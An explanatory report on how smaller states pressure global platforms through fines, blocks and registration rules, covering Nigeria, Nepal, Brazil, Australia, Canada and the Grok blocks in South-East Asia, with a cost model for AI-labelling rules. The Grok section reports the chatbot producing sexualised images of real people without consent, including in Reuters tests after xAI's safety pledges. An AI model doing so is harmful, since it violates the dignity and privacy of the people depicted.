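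In July 2024 Nigeria's consumer protection commission, the FCCPC, fined Meta $220 million after a 38-month investigation into WhatsApp's privacy policy and the company's handling of Nigerians' data. The advertising regulator sought a further $37.5 million over advertisements it had not approved, and the data protection commission sought $32.8 million. The three amounts total about $290 million, or roughly half a day of Meta's revenue.

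In April 2025, a competition tribunal rejected Meta's appeal against the largest fine and gave the company 60 days to pay. In the data protection case, Meta told a court in Abuja that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria to avoid enforcement. The FCCPC called this an attempt to turn the public against the regulator and pointed out that leaving the country would not cancel the fine.

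Neither side followed through. Facebook and Instagram stayed online, and in October 2025 Meta and the data protection commission told the court that they were settling the $32.8 million case. Reports are less clear about how much Meta has paid Nigeria in total than about how much Nigeria demanded.

A fine of this size can give a smaller state a bargaining position even if it never collects the full sum. Nigeria's large and growing number of users and Meta's staff in Lagos also strengthened its position. But the case is a limited precedent for labelling. Nigeria had three years to build a case against one company policy that applied to every user, so it did not have to prove anything about individual posts. A regulator seeking to fine a platform $220 million over missing AI labels would need to show a failure across the whole service.

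### Australia and the worldwide order

Australia tested whether a national regulator can control what people in other countries see. On 15 April 2024 a teenager stabbed a bishop, Mar Mari Emmanuel, during a livestreamed service in Sydney. The eSafety Commissioner ordered Meta and X to remove video of the attack. X hid 65 posts from users in Australia but left them visible abroad. The commissioner replied that Australians could still reach them with a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location.

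On 22 April the Federal Court temporarily ordered X to hide the posts from everyone. On 13 May Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused to extend that order. The law required X to take "reasonable" steps, and Kennett held that worldwide removal went beyond them because it would let Australia decide what people in other countries could watch. He added that an American court would be very unlikely to enforce such an order. The commissioner dropped the case on 5 June.

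A platform can show visible AI labels in one country only, so the ruling does not threaten them. It matters more for hidden markings, which work only if providers apply them worldwide. A judge might find an order to mark content much more reasonable than an order to remove it, because marking doesn't stop foreign viewers from seeing anything. But a small state that ordered worldwide marking would still face the same objection about scope and the same trouble enforcing the order in the United States.

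### Tariffs, visas and trade deals

Since 2025 the US government has responded to some foreign rules on American platforms with penalties. On 21 February 2025 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on "overseas extortion" of American companies. It told officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations they judged discriminatory.

Trump broke off trade talks with Canada on 27 June 2025 over its tax on the revenue of large digital companies, and Canada withdrew the tax two days later, just before the first payments fell due. Brazil resisted when Trump announced a 50% tariff on its goods in July, citing the prosecution of the former president Jair Bolsonaro and court orders to American social media companies. The United States also revoked the visa of Alexandre de Moraes, the judge behind many of those orders, and then put him under financial sanctions.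 Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro anyway. By the end of the year the United States had lifted the sanctions and exempted coffee, beef and other foods from the tariff.

Visa bans do much less harm to the United States than tariffs, which also raise prices for American buyers. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a policy of refusing visas to foreign officials who censor speech that the US constitution protects. In December the State Department applied it to five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. The other four worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. The bans affect individuals rather than ministry budgets, so a regulator who hopes to study, work or visit relatives in the United States might hesitate to approve a fine.

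The United States has written some of this pressure into trade agreements. In October 2025 Malaysia and Cambodia agreed not to levy digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies. Malaysia also promised not to make US social media and cloud companies pay a share of their Malaysian revenue into a domestic fund. South Korea agreed the following month that its rules on digital services would not discriminate against US companies or create unnecessary barriers for them.

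These clauses leave room for a labelling law that treats all companies alike. Malaysia's promise did not stop it from extending its platform licences in January 2026 to every service with 8 million users. The dispute would be over thresholds, because a rule that applies only to the largest platforms will cover mostly American ones. Taiwan could fairly easily rebut a claim that it targets American companies, since its list of four also includes TikTok and the Japanese company behind LINE.

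The threat became harder to carry out in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. The ruling also weakened the trade deals, because relief from those tariffs was much of what the other countries had received in return. The US government can still use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs after an investigation into a particular country's practices. In July 2025 it opened a Section 301 investigation into Brazil that covered digital trade.

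Taiwan's record suggests that US pressure does not prevent enforcement of every rule. Taiwan was negotiating with Washington over tariffs when it issued its fines in 2025, and the third came two weeks after a 20% US tariff on its goods took effect. It fined Meta again a year later. It probably helped that the fines were small and that fighting fraud is hard to present as censorship.

### Free speech and sovereignty

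US officials argue, among other things, that foreign governments write rules aimed at a handful of successful American companies and then use the fines as revenue. That suspicion is reasonable when a law's size threshold falls just below Facebook and just above a local competitor. It is a poor explanation of Taiwan's fines, since NT$28.5 million would hardly cover the cost of enforcing the law.

The other part concerns speech, because platforms prefer one set of rules for the whole world, and a strict law in one country can therefore change what Americans are able to post at home. Rubio objected in particular to foreign officials who demand that American platforms adopt global moderation policies, or who threaten people with arrest for posts they wrote in the United States. The Australian order over the stabbing video is a good example of what Rubio objected to, and an Australian judge took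 much the same view of it.

A labelling duty leaves content up but forces a company to say something, and American courts are suspicious of compelled speech too. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a Californian law on election deepfakes. The law would have required a notice on parody videos, and the judge found that the notice would have filled the whole screen of the video in the case. American courts let governments require businesses to state plain facts about what they sell, and an "AI-generated" notice fits that exception much better on an advertisement than on a political joke.

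Other governments reply that a company doing business in a country must follow its laws, as importers of food or medicine do. When the United States banned Breton, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, called it "intimidation and coercion" against Europe's digital sovereignty. Critics can also point out that the United States regulates platforms itself. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or see it banned, and in 2025 it ordered platforms to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

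The sovereignty argument is strongest when a rule applies only within the country and treats foreign and domestic companies alike. It is weaker when the government also wants to control what its critics can say, because the same argument could be used to defend Vietnam's demand to hide activists' pages as readily as Taiwan's demand to label a fake billionaire. A visible label for viewers in one country applies only there, while a requirement to mark content worldwide reaches beyond its borders. However, California also requires large AI providers to mark their output, so American companies face that demand at home too.

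## Blocking a service

A state that cannot collect a fine from a foreign platform can still order telecom operators to block it, because they are domestic companies that depend on state licences. The results have varied widely. Three South-East Asian states blocked the chatbot Grok in January 2026 and received promises from its owner within weeks. When Nepal blocked 26 platforms in September 2025, none of the large ones gave way, and the prime minister resigned five days later.

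### How operators cut off a service

When someone opens Facebook, their phone looks up the numerical address of facebook.com in a directory, the Domain Name System (DNS), and then connects to that address. An operator can stop its own directory from answering or drop all traffic to the address. It can also read the site's name, which usually travels unencrypted at the start of a connection, and cut or slow the connection, as Turkish operators did during protests. Users can get round a DNS block by switching to another directory in their phone's settings, and round most other blocks with a virtual private network (VPN).

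Encryption hides nearly everything about a visit except the site's name. An internet provider cannot see which video somebody is watching, so it cannot block a single post or put an AI label on one. Bijay Kumar Roy, who coordinates the Nepali government's task force on social media, said that providers can block only whole domains and gave this as the reason for negotiating directly with Meta and TikTok over false flood videos, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Government asks Meta, TikTok to remove graphic flood content, misinformation* (2026).

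A block can also fail when a service's addresses change. In September 2024, while Brazil was blocking X, the company moved its traffic to Cloudflare, a network that serves many unrelated websites from shared addresses. Internet providers could not block the new addresses without cutting off other sites, so many Brazilians regained access to X for about a day. X said this was inadvertent.

Apple and Google can withdraw an app from one country's store. This stops new downloads and updates but leaves the app working on phones that already have it. The Brazilian judge who blocked X ordered both companies to remove it, then suspended that part of the order the same day.

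Blocking a service takes work even when internet providers cooperate. In Nepal, a two-person technical team collected the platforms' addresses and coordinated through a group on Viber, one of the few messaging services the government had not blocked. The head of the internet providers' association expected the block to take several days, and meanwhile services worked in some areas but not others, according to Prasain in *Only Hamro Patro, X respond as Nepal blocks 26 social media platforms*.

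The costs of a block fall largely on people and companies inside the country. Ncell, a Nepali mobile operator, told Prasain that social media made up half its internet traffic. Nepal's telecom companies lost about 5 billion rupees (roughly $37 million) during an earlier nine-month TikTok ban. Online sellers have to find their customers again on whatever service is still open. The platform loses its income from the country, but in a small market that may be less than the operators lose.

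### Three blocks on Grok

Grok, made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is available both as a separate chatbot and as an account on X. In the first days of January 2026, users were asking the account to alter photographs of real women, and some children, to show them in bikinis or less, and it posted the results publicly.

Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January. X's replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images, and the regulator concluded that they did not address the risks in Grok's design, according to Newswav's *MCMC temporarily restricts access to Grok AI in Malaysia* (2026). Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, on 10 January, calling the images a serious violation of human rights and dignity (Nangoy, *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*, 2026). Malaysia followed on 11 January. The Philippines announced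 a ban on 15 January, and its telecom regulator blocked Grok within 24 hours of the government's request.

| State | Blocked | Reopened | What the company promised | What the state relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February, conditionally | Stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal rules and a procedure for incidents | A written commitment, which the ministry said it would keep evaluating |
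| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | Preventive measures that complied with Malaysian law | X's explanations and "initial confirmation" that the measures were in place |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | Removal of image-manipulation tools that could make deepfakes, and of all pornography | xAI's pledge, and a check by officials |

MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026) covers X Corp's promises to Indonesia, and a report by Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency, gives the Malaysian regulator's reasons. Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI after xAI issues safety pledge* (2026) lists what xAI told the Philippines it would disable. The Sun Malaysia's *Philippines lifts ban on Musk’s Grok AI after content changes* reports that xAI agreed to make those changes for the Philippine market.

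None of the three governments appears to have published test results. Renato Paraiso, deputy head of the Philippines' cybercrime centre, said officials had examined xAI's safeguards and were satisfied, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). But when the centre announced that it would lift the block, it still expected to meet xAI formally to settle the terms. Malaysia accepted X's confirmation and promised to monitor. An Indonesian official, Alexander Sabar, said X's letter was the basis for an evaluation and did not end monitoring, according to MARKETECH APAC's *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (2026).

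The best public test came from nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain, who gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked it to sexualise them, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok did so in 45 of 55 attempts (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and in 29 of 43 (67%) between 27 and 28 January, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's chatbots refused the same or nearly the same requests every time. Grok's public account on X had stopped producing a flood of such images, but the chatbot still produced them.

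The results show that X's promises were weak evidence of what Grok would produce. They cannot show that X broke those promises in Jakarta, Kuala Lumpur or Manila, because nobody ran the test from those cities and the reporters did not ask for nudity. Malaysia and the Philippines had already restored access to the service by the second round.

### What the blocks added to the pressure on X

X changed Grok worldwide during the blocks. Around 9 January it restricted Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). It also said it would geo-restrict generating such images wherever they were illegal. Subscribers could still create and edit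 other images with Grok, according to The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use*.

The Philippine block cannot have caused a change that X announced two days earlier. Indonesia's and Malaysia's blocks could have contributed, but X also faced much larger threats elsewhere. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, had contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on the 12th, and could fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The European Commission had ordered X on 8 January to keep its internal documents about Grok. X made its announcement on the 14th, just after Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, had told Parliament that the company was acting to comply with British law, according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. The timing suggests that pressure from Britain mattered more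 than the blocks in South-East Asia, although X may have had more than one reason.

The clearest result of the blocks, apart from the worldwide change, is the Philippine pledge. It went further than that change because it covered image manipulation in general, not just revealing clothing. If xAI kept it, Filipinos got a safer tool than British users did. In early January, Malaysia received a response that its communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, called unsatisfactory. By the 21st, X's representatives were meeting with the ministry and the regulator.

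Britain's investigation was slower and more thorough. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open on 14 October, nine months after it began. Ofcom had used formal powers to collect evidence, and in doing so found that some age-restricted pornography on X was visible to accounts that had not proved their age. X then fixed the problem. None of the three South-East Asian governments is known to have gathered evidence on that scale.

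The blocks caused little disruption in the countries that imposed them, because Grok was one chatbot among many. Bernama quoted Fahmi as stressing that the restriction covered Grok and not the whole of X. The operators could block Grok's own website, but the Grok account replied to users over X's domain, so only X could disable it without cutting off the rest of the platform.

It also helped that all three governments had blocked or restricted sites before over pornography, gambling or illegal sales, so they had the laws and working arrangements ready (Trajano, 2026, *Grok*). Trajano warns that separate national bans can push harmful content into less regulated places and encourage people to evade the block.

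### Nepal's ban on 26 platforms

Nepal blocked services twice, starting with TikTok in November 2023. The government said the app threatened social harmony. It lifted the ban in August 2024 after TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, agreed to comply with Nepali rules and TikTok registered with the communications ministry.

The registration rule came from a directive that took effect the same month as the TikTok ban. Social media companies had to register with the ministry, obtain a licence within three months and renew it every three years. They also had to name a local contact, someone to handle complaints and someone responsible for self-regulation, DW reported. The ministry published five notices over nearly two years but wrote directly only to Meta and X, according to Setopati, a Nepali news site. A senior ministry official said Meta had repeatedly refused to register, according to the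 Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ).

On 25 August 2025, citing a Supreme Court order, Nepal's cabinet gave platforms seven days to register. Five had done so by the deadline: TikTok, Viber, Nimbuzz, WeTalk and Poppo Live. Telegram, which the government had ordered blocked in July, and one other service were still registering. On 4 September the telecom regulator listed 26 others for blocking, including Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, YouTube, X, LinkedIn, Signal and Hamro Patro, a popular Nepali app.

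A ministry spokesman said any platform would be active again on the day it applied. Hamro Patro applied at once. X's Singapore office emailed to ask which documents the company needed, and Meta made enquiries, but no large foreign platform had formally applied by 6 September, according to Satyal in *No major social media platforms begin registration process in Nepal after ban*.

The companies probably considered what registering might lead to. A bill then before parliament would have required government approval for every platform and fined those that broke its conditions up to 10 million rupees (about $70,000). Users who spread false information under a fake identity could have gone to prison for five years, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Government moves to withdraw Social Media Bill* (2026). It would have been easier to get a registered company with a named contact in Kathmandu to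 help enforce the law. The communications minister, Prithvi Subba Gurung, said X declined to register because of corruption and a lack of transparency in Nepal.

At the start of 2024, Facebook had 13.5 million users in Nepal, a country of about 30 million. After the ban, users moved to TikTok and Viber or installed VPNs. Shopkeepers who sold through Facebook and Instagram followed their customers, just before the busiest festival season. By 8 September, traffic through VPNs and alternative directories was so heavy that internet providers warned of a shutdown, and some briefly reopened social media, according to *Social media ban lifted in Nepal, registration case 'closed'* (Dinesh, 2025).

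That day young people protested in Kathmandu against corruption and the ban, and police fired on them. Nineteen people died. The cabinet lifted the ban that night, about five days after imposing it. On 9 September crowds burned Parliament, the Supreme Court and the main government complex, and Prime Minister KP Sharma Oli resigned. At least 76 people died over the two days, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). A government inquiry attributed 22 of the deaths to the first day's events and 54 to the second day's. Nepal News reported that security forces shot 20 of those 54 and that most of the rest died in arson and rioting.

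The inquiry also named anger over corruption as a cause, and Gurung insisted that protesters had used the ban as a pretext. But the ban gave people with many grievances one that affected almost all of them on the same day. TikTok also stayed available during the ban. Nepal's human rights commission later found that a TikTok account had urged followers to bring petrol bombs, and that AI-generated images of government buildings in flames had circulated before the protest, according to ThePrint's *Use of lethal force, Oli & Lamichhane under lens* (2026).

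Meta, X and Google had still not registered when their services came back. The interim government withdrew the social media bill in February 2026, and the upper house endorsed the withdrawal unanimously, according to Himal Press' *Upper house endorses proposal to withdraw Social Media Bill* (2026). The bill would have made creating and spreading deepfakes an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. In June the ministry amended its broadcasting rules to require streaming services to register. The Nepali news site Online Khabar asked in its headline whether Netflix and YouTube would come.

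The government has gone back to making requests of social networks. After floods on the Bhotekoshi river in August 2026, officials met Nepal-based representatives of Meta and TikTok and asked them to remove AI-generated videos, graphic images and fraudulent donation codes as soon as officials flagged them, and to adjust their algorithms to catch such material automatically. Roy's remark about whole domains suggests that he did not see another block as a practical way to get the companies to do this.

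### Nigeria, Albania and Brazil

Nigeria blocked a single platform for much longer. In June 2021 Twitter deleted a post in which President Muhammadu Buhari had threatened separatists, and two days later the government ordered operators to block the service. The block lasted seven months. When it ended in January 2022, officials announced that Twitter had agreed to register a Nigerian company, appoint a country representative and pay local taxes. Twitter said only that it was pleased to be back and committed to Nigeria. The evidence for the concessions therefore comes mostly from the government, which needed to justify the ban.

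Albania's block on TikTok had less to do with bargaining. After a schoolboy stabbed a 14-year-old to death in November 2024, Prime Minister Edi Rama blamed social media, and in March 2025 the government ordered operators to block TikTok for a year. TikTok said it had found no evidence that either boy had an account. Officials discussed age checks and parental controls with the company, but the ban had a fixed length, so TikTok could not count on ending it early by adding them.

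Brazil is a far bigger market for X than any of these countries, and X met all of Brazil's demands within 39 days of being blocked. Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court ordered the block on 30 August 2024, after X missed a 24-hour deadline to name a legal representative, and a five-judge panel upheld the order unanimously. Anyone who used a VPN to reach X faced a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. Bluesky gained more than 2 million users within days, most of them Brazilian. X came back on 8 October, after naming a representative, suspending the accounts the court had listed and paying 28.6 million reais (about $5.2 million) in fines.

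### Why some blocks won concessions

Nepal's two bans are the most useful comparison, because Nepal demanded much the same thing both times. TikTok registered after being blocked on its own for nine months. Its users and advertisers could move to Facebook or YouTube during the ban, and every month made it harder to win them back. When Nepal blocked nearly all the large platforms together, none of them lost many users or advertisers to the others. TikTok and Viber gained, but the ban lasted only five days, too short for that to worry Meta. X had much more reason to worry about Bluesky in Brazil.

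A narrower block also disrupts the public less. When Malaysia blocked one chatbot, people who used it for harmless purposes could switch to several others, and few people wanted to defend the pictures it made of strangers in bikinis. Nepal's block cut people off from services they used to run shops and call relatives abroad, because Meta had not completed a registration form.

What the government demands also matters. A company can turn off an image tool, name a representative or pay a fine in a day, and the government can confirm it. Registration in Nepal was just as quick on paper, but it led to licence renewals and possibly a harsh new law. Indonesia's similar demand in 2022 succeeded, but Indonesia had a much larger market, and the biggest social networks had registered before it blocked anyone.

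The Grok blocks were probably more effective because several states acted at the same time. X had to answer regulators in London and Brussels anyway, so a promise to Manila took little extra effort. But Nigeria and Brazil won concessions without any other country's help, so joint action is useful but not essential. This comparison rests on a handful of well-known blocks and leaves out most of the cases in which a threat was enough, such as in Brazil in March 2022, when Telegram complied within two days of the order.

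For AI labelling, this record favours blocking the tool over blocking the platform. A government that blocked a video generator for leaving out the required marking would have a narrow target and a demand the provider could meet. The block would have limited effect, because the finance minister clip could still come from someone in another country where the generator remained available. To punish a platform for distributing unlabelled content, the government would have to block all of Instagram or TikTok, which is much closer to what Nepal did. Many people are unlikely to accept losing either one over missing labels.

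### Is blocking proportionate?

Human-rights groups object that blocking a service punishes its users for the conduct of the company that runs it. Kian Vesteinsson, an analyst at the US nonprofit Freedom House, accepted that governments may regulate platforms but said Nepal's method caused "wildly disproportionate harms", according to the Internet Society. Tens of millions of people lost access to services they used for work, school, family and health information.

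Courts and treaty bodies have mostly opposed broad blocks. The UN Human Rights Committee said in 2011 that restrictions on websites should generally target specific content, and that general bans on a site's operation are incompatible with freedom of expression. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey for blocking all of Google Sites to cut off access to one page. In July 2022 a West African regional court held that Nigeria's Twitter ban had been unlawful. Nepal's human rights commission also objected to the form of Nepal's ban, because the Oli government had imposed it by executive directive rather than legislation.

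Regulators answer that a block can be temporary, limited and a last resort. Malaysia's regulator sent two notices before it restricted Grok, and called the restriction "preventive and proportionate". Nepal's ministry had made requests for almost two years that Meta and X had not met. A government that rules out blocking may have no other way to put pressure on a company that ignores its letters and keeps no money in the country. This argument supports blocking Grok much better than blocking 26 platforms at once, because most people in Malaysia could still communicate as before.

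In Britain, Ofcom has to ask a court to block a service, and the court may do so only if a block is appropriate and proportionate to preventing significant harm. The court can also order payment companies or advertisers to withdraw from the service, which puts pressure on the platform while leaving its users connected.

These safeguards take time. In October 2026 Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a parliamentary committee that a process led by the courts cannot be particularly quick. In *Online Safety Act*, Griffiths (2026) also complained that Ofcom can seek an order only while a breach continues, so a foreign site can escape a block by hiding itself from British users, even if it leaves its fine unpaid. He suggests giving Ofcom a limited power of its own to require urgent interim action. A smaller state that copied the British procedure would be much less likely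 to repeat Nepal's ban, but it could not have blocked Grok within a day.

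## How a platform chooses between complying, ignoring and withdrawing

Meta ignored Nepal's registration rule until operators cut it off, while X promised three South-East Asian governments a safer Grok within weeks. Both companies were probably weighing much the same costs. A platform can compare the cost of complying with a national rule, the risk of ignoring it, and the income it would lose by withdrawing the service or feature covered. Nobody outside the companies knows the real figures, but made-up ones are enough to show which costs a small state can influence.

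### A rough comparison of costs

Over one year, the costs are roughly these:

- ignoring the rule costs pF + qRd, where p is the chance of a fine, F the size of the fine, q the chance of a block, R the platform's yearly revenue in the country and d the share of the year that the block lasts;
- complying costs C + K, where C is the cost of building and running what the law asks for, and K is the cost of other states copying the rule;
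- withdrawing costs the revenue that the platform loses with the feature.

Multiplying an amount by its chance gives an average, so a 10% chance of a $1 million fine counts as $100,000.

Suppose a platform earns $100 million a year in a country that has just required it to label advertisements made with AI. The largest fine is $20,400, as in South Korea, and the regulator is certain to impose it. The other figures in this example are illustrative. The fine equals less than two hours of the platform's revenue in the country. There is also a 5% chance that the government blocks the platform for ten days, which would cost it about $2.74 million in revenue. The expected loss from a block is therefore about $137,000. Adding the fine brings the expected cost of ignoring the law to about $157,000, of which 87% comes from the risk of a block.

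Building a system to check and label advertisements for this one country might cost the platform $2 million. It could instead refuse AI-made advertisements there and lose $500,000 in sales. Ignoring the law is much cheaper than either here, but the cheapest option depends on the circumstances.

| Circumstances | Ignore | Comply | Withdraw | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform must build the label from scratch | $157,000 | $2,000,000 | $500,000 | Ignore |
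| The label already exists for another market | $157,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 | Comply |
| The label exists, but ten more countries would copy the rule | $157,000 | $550,000 | $500,000 | Ignore |
| The platform must build the label, and the law allows a $220 million fine with a 1% chance of being imposed | $2,337,000 | $2,000,000 | $500,000 | Withdraw |

If the platform already labels AI advertisements in another market, it only has to translate the label and switch it on, which costs $50,000 in this example. Complying becomes the cheapest choice even though the country has not raised the fine or made a block more likely. A small state can therefore gain a lot by asking for a label that the platform already uses elsewhere.

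The possibility that other countries will copy the rule can reverse this. If ten of them did, at $50,000 each, complying in all eleven countries would cost $550,000. K would be much lower if all ten accepted the same label, and much higher if each wanted its own wording, size and position. Taiwan's officials are keeping both C and K low by not asking for a standard size or position.

A $220 million fine, the size of Nigeria's largest on Meta, makes ignoring the law too expensive even if the platform has only a 1% chance of paying it. But the platform responds by dropping the advertisements, because that costs a quarter as much as building the label. A more credible threat of blocking would have the same effect. With the small Korean fine, the platform would refuse AI-made advertisements once the chance of a ten-day block passed about 17.5%, and more pressure would never make building the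 label the cheapest choice. Pressure can stop a platform from ignoring a rule, but whether it then complies or withdraws depends on how the cost of complying compares with the revenue from the feature.

A platform also does not automatically offer a feature in one country because it already has it in another. In August 2026 Meta agreed to add safety features for teenagers, including a two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift, in a US court settlement worth up to $18 billion. Meta said the changes were specific to the United States (Karadeglija, 2026, *New child safety measures Meta pledged in U.S. settlement not coming to Canada*). Canada had no equivalent settlement, so Meta risked nothing there by leaving them out. A daily limit also reduces the time people spend looking at advertisements, and that loss is part of C. An AI label probably reduces viewing time much less, but it may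 still put off advertisers who would prefer customers not to know that their advertisements were made with AI.

### Blocking news in Australia and Canada

In February 2021 Australia's parliament was about to pass a law that could make Facebook and Google pay publishers for news. If a platform and a publisher could not agree on a price, an arbitrator would choose one. On 18 February Facebook stopped Australians from seeing or sharing news on its platform. It also hid the pages of some health departments, emergency services and charities, but soon restored them.

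The government amended the bill within a week. The minister would have to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before applying the law to it, and mediation would have to come before any arbitration. Facebook brought news back. Nieman Lab (2023) summarised the outcome as Australia backtracking and Facebook then doing the same. Facebook signed deals with several Australian publishers, but in March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew them.

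Canada passed a similar law, the Online News Act, in June 2023, and Meta began removing news there on 1 August. According to Fortune (2023), people in Canada could no longer see news from any outlet, Canadian or foreign, while users elsewhere noticed no change. Meta argued that publishers gained more from its platforms than it gained from them.

Meta could easily have afforded the payment. In September 2023 the Canadian government estimated that its draft rules would cost Facebook about C$62 million a year, about as much as Meta earned every two hours in 2025. But Canada produces only about 2% of the world's economic output. If every country had demanded a payment in proportion to its output, the total would have been around C$3 billion a year. That makes K a plausible reason for Meta's decision.

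Meta also seems to have lost few users by withdrawing, although publishers lost much of their audience. The web-traffic firm Similarweb found that Canadians' use of Facebook stayed roughly the same in the first weeks of the block.

Under the draft rules, Google would have paid about C$172 million a year, more than Facebook, but news matters more to its search engine than to Facebook. It negotiated a fixed C$100 million instead, which also spared it from bargaining with every publisher separately. Google signed an agreement with the Canadian Journalism Collective, which distributes the money, on 6 June 2024 and asked to be exempted from the law the next day. The regulator approved the exemption on 28 October (CRTC, 2024).

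Canada got money from Google and a news blackout on Meta's platforms. Geist (2024), a Canadian law professor, wrote that publishers would welcome Google's money but that it came at a "steep price", including lost deals.

These disputes are an imperfect guide to labelling because both were about payments. A law that requires a line of text under a video gives a platform less reason to leave, particularly if it already shows that line elsewhere.

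### Withdrawing political advertising

The closest parallels to labelling rules are rules that make platforms disclose information about political advertising. Google has several times stopped selling political advertisements rather than follow these rules, even in large markets.

In February 2024 Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, adopted Resolution 23,732. *Current Challenges in Digital Elections*, a study published by the Weizenbaum Institute in Germany, lists public advertisement libraries and rules on AI-generated content among the resolution's main innovations. According to Digital Watch's *Google to cease political ads in Brazil ahead of 2024 electoral resolutions*, Google's existing reports in Brazil covered advertisements about federal and state candidates, while the resolution also covered matters such as government proposals, bills and voting rights. The duties also applied outside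 election years, and the court could order a platform to run corrections free of charge if someone had improperly paid to promote falsehoods.

On 24 April 2024 Google announced in *Update to Political Content policy (April 2024)* (2024) that it would ban political advertisements in Brazil from May. NetLab UFRJ's *Google Reduces Transparency of Political Ads in Brazil and Disobeys TSE Resolution* (2024), a note from a research lab in Rio de Janeiro, presents the ban as Google's response to the new duty to run an ad library searchable by keyword.

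Meta kept selling political advertisements in Brazil, and its *Anúncios Facebook e Instagram* (2026) explains to parties and candidates how to buy them for the 2026 elections. Meta had run a public library of political advertisements there since 2018, so it already had most of what the court wanted. Google probably had more to build and less revenue at stake.

Google still had the ban in place for the 2026 elections, according to Google's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), a compliance plan that it filed with the court. Because of the ban, it did not take part in the court's registration scheme for companies that carry political advertising. Yet the same plan describes several AI labelling features that Google offers in Brazil:

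- YouTube asks uploaders to declare realistic content that they made or substantially altered with AI, and can label it itself if they repeatedly fail to do so;
- YouTube can automatically label videos made with its own AI tools, videos that carry standard provenance metadata and videos that its systems detect as AI-made;
- candidates can register their faces with YouTube, which then looks for AI copies in new uploads and lets them request removal.

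Google built these labelling features for use in many countries, so offering them in Brazil costs it little. In the same country, it dropped advertising that would have needed new systems. Both choices fit the cost comparison well, although Google would probably have offered the AI labels without a Brazilian rule.

Withdrawing did not necessarily make political advertising in Brazil more transparent. NetLab criticised how poorly Google moderated political advertisements, and any that get past the ban can run without the disclosures that the court wanted. In its plan, Google cites a search of its transparency site that returns no political advertisements since 1 May 2024. But that search presumably finds only advertisements that Google has classified as political, so it cannot show how many Google missed.

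Google also withdrew from political advertising in the EU, a far larger market. In *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, Kroeber-Riel (2024) announced that Google would stop before a new EU regulation took effect in October 2025. She said that the regulation defined political advertisements too broadly for Google to identify them reliably at scale, that there was no dependable data on local elections across 27 countries, and that detailed guidance might arrive only months before the start date. In July 2025 Meta announced that it would also stop selling political, electoral and social-issue advertising in the EU from October.

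Since 2019, Google had required election advertisers in the EU to verify their identity and show who had paid, and it had rules on disclosing synthetic content. Its existing system covered much of what the law required, but not the law's wider definition. Ignoring the law risked fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, or about $12 billion for Meta on its 2025 revenue. Political advertisements bring in a small part of either company's income, so, as in the example with the $220 million fine, the risk of a large penalty led both companies to close that line of business.

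Kroeber-Riel also mentions earlier withdrawals from political advertising in France and Canada. In Canada, Google and Meta each gave up the service that mattered less to its business. Google stopped selling political advertisements before the 2019 federal election, when a new law required platforms to publish a register of them promptly. Facebook, now Meta, kept selling them and adapted its ad library. Four years later, Google paid to keep news in Canada and Meta withdrew it.

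AI labelling laws have the same definition problem that Google raised about political advertising. If a small state does not settle borderline cases, such as beauty filters, C is larger because the platform has to pay reviewers, deal with complaints and risk fines for mistakes.

### What the comparison leaves out

Outsiders cannot measure K, so anyone can explain a withdrawal by assuming K was large. The comparison is therefore more useful for showing a state what it could change than for predicting what a company will do. It also leaves out several things that may not have a price.

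Bad publicity can also affect a platform's choice. In August 2023, when wildfires forced people to leave Yellowknife in northern Canada, ministers asked Meta to lift its news block, and Meta refused. It evidently judged that it could bear the criticism. Refusing to label a fake finance minister during a run on the banks would be harder to defend, because Meta could not present it as a dispute with publishers over money. Facebook quickly restored the Australian health pages, which suggests that some embarrassments matter to it.

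Threats to staff can make a company comply with a rule it could otherwise ignore. Apple and Google removed the Russian voting app because of such threats. No sensible company would treat the risk of an employee's imprisonment as a financial cost. A company with no staff in a country does not face that risk there.

A platform's home government can affect this choice by making the rule less likely to survive. The Canadian Press' *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026) relays a Politico report that Canada and Meta nearly reached an agreement before Canada's trade talks with the United States collapsed in August. Meta would have restored news, sought commercial deals with publishers and paid for two jobs at the Canadian Journalism Collective in exchange for an exemption from the law. Canada's culture minister, Marc Miller, would not discuss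 the talks.

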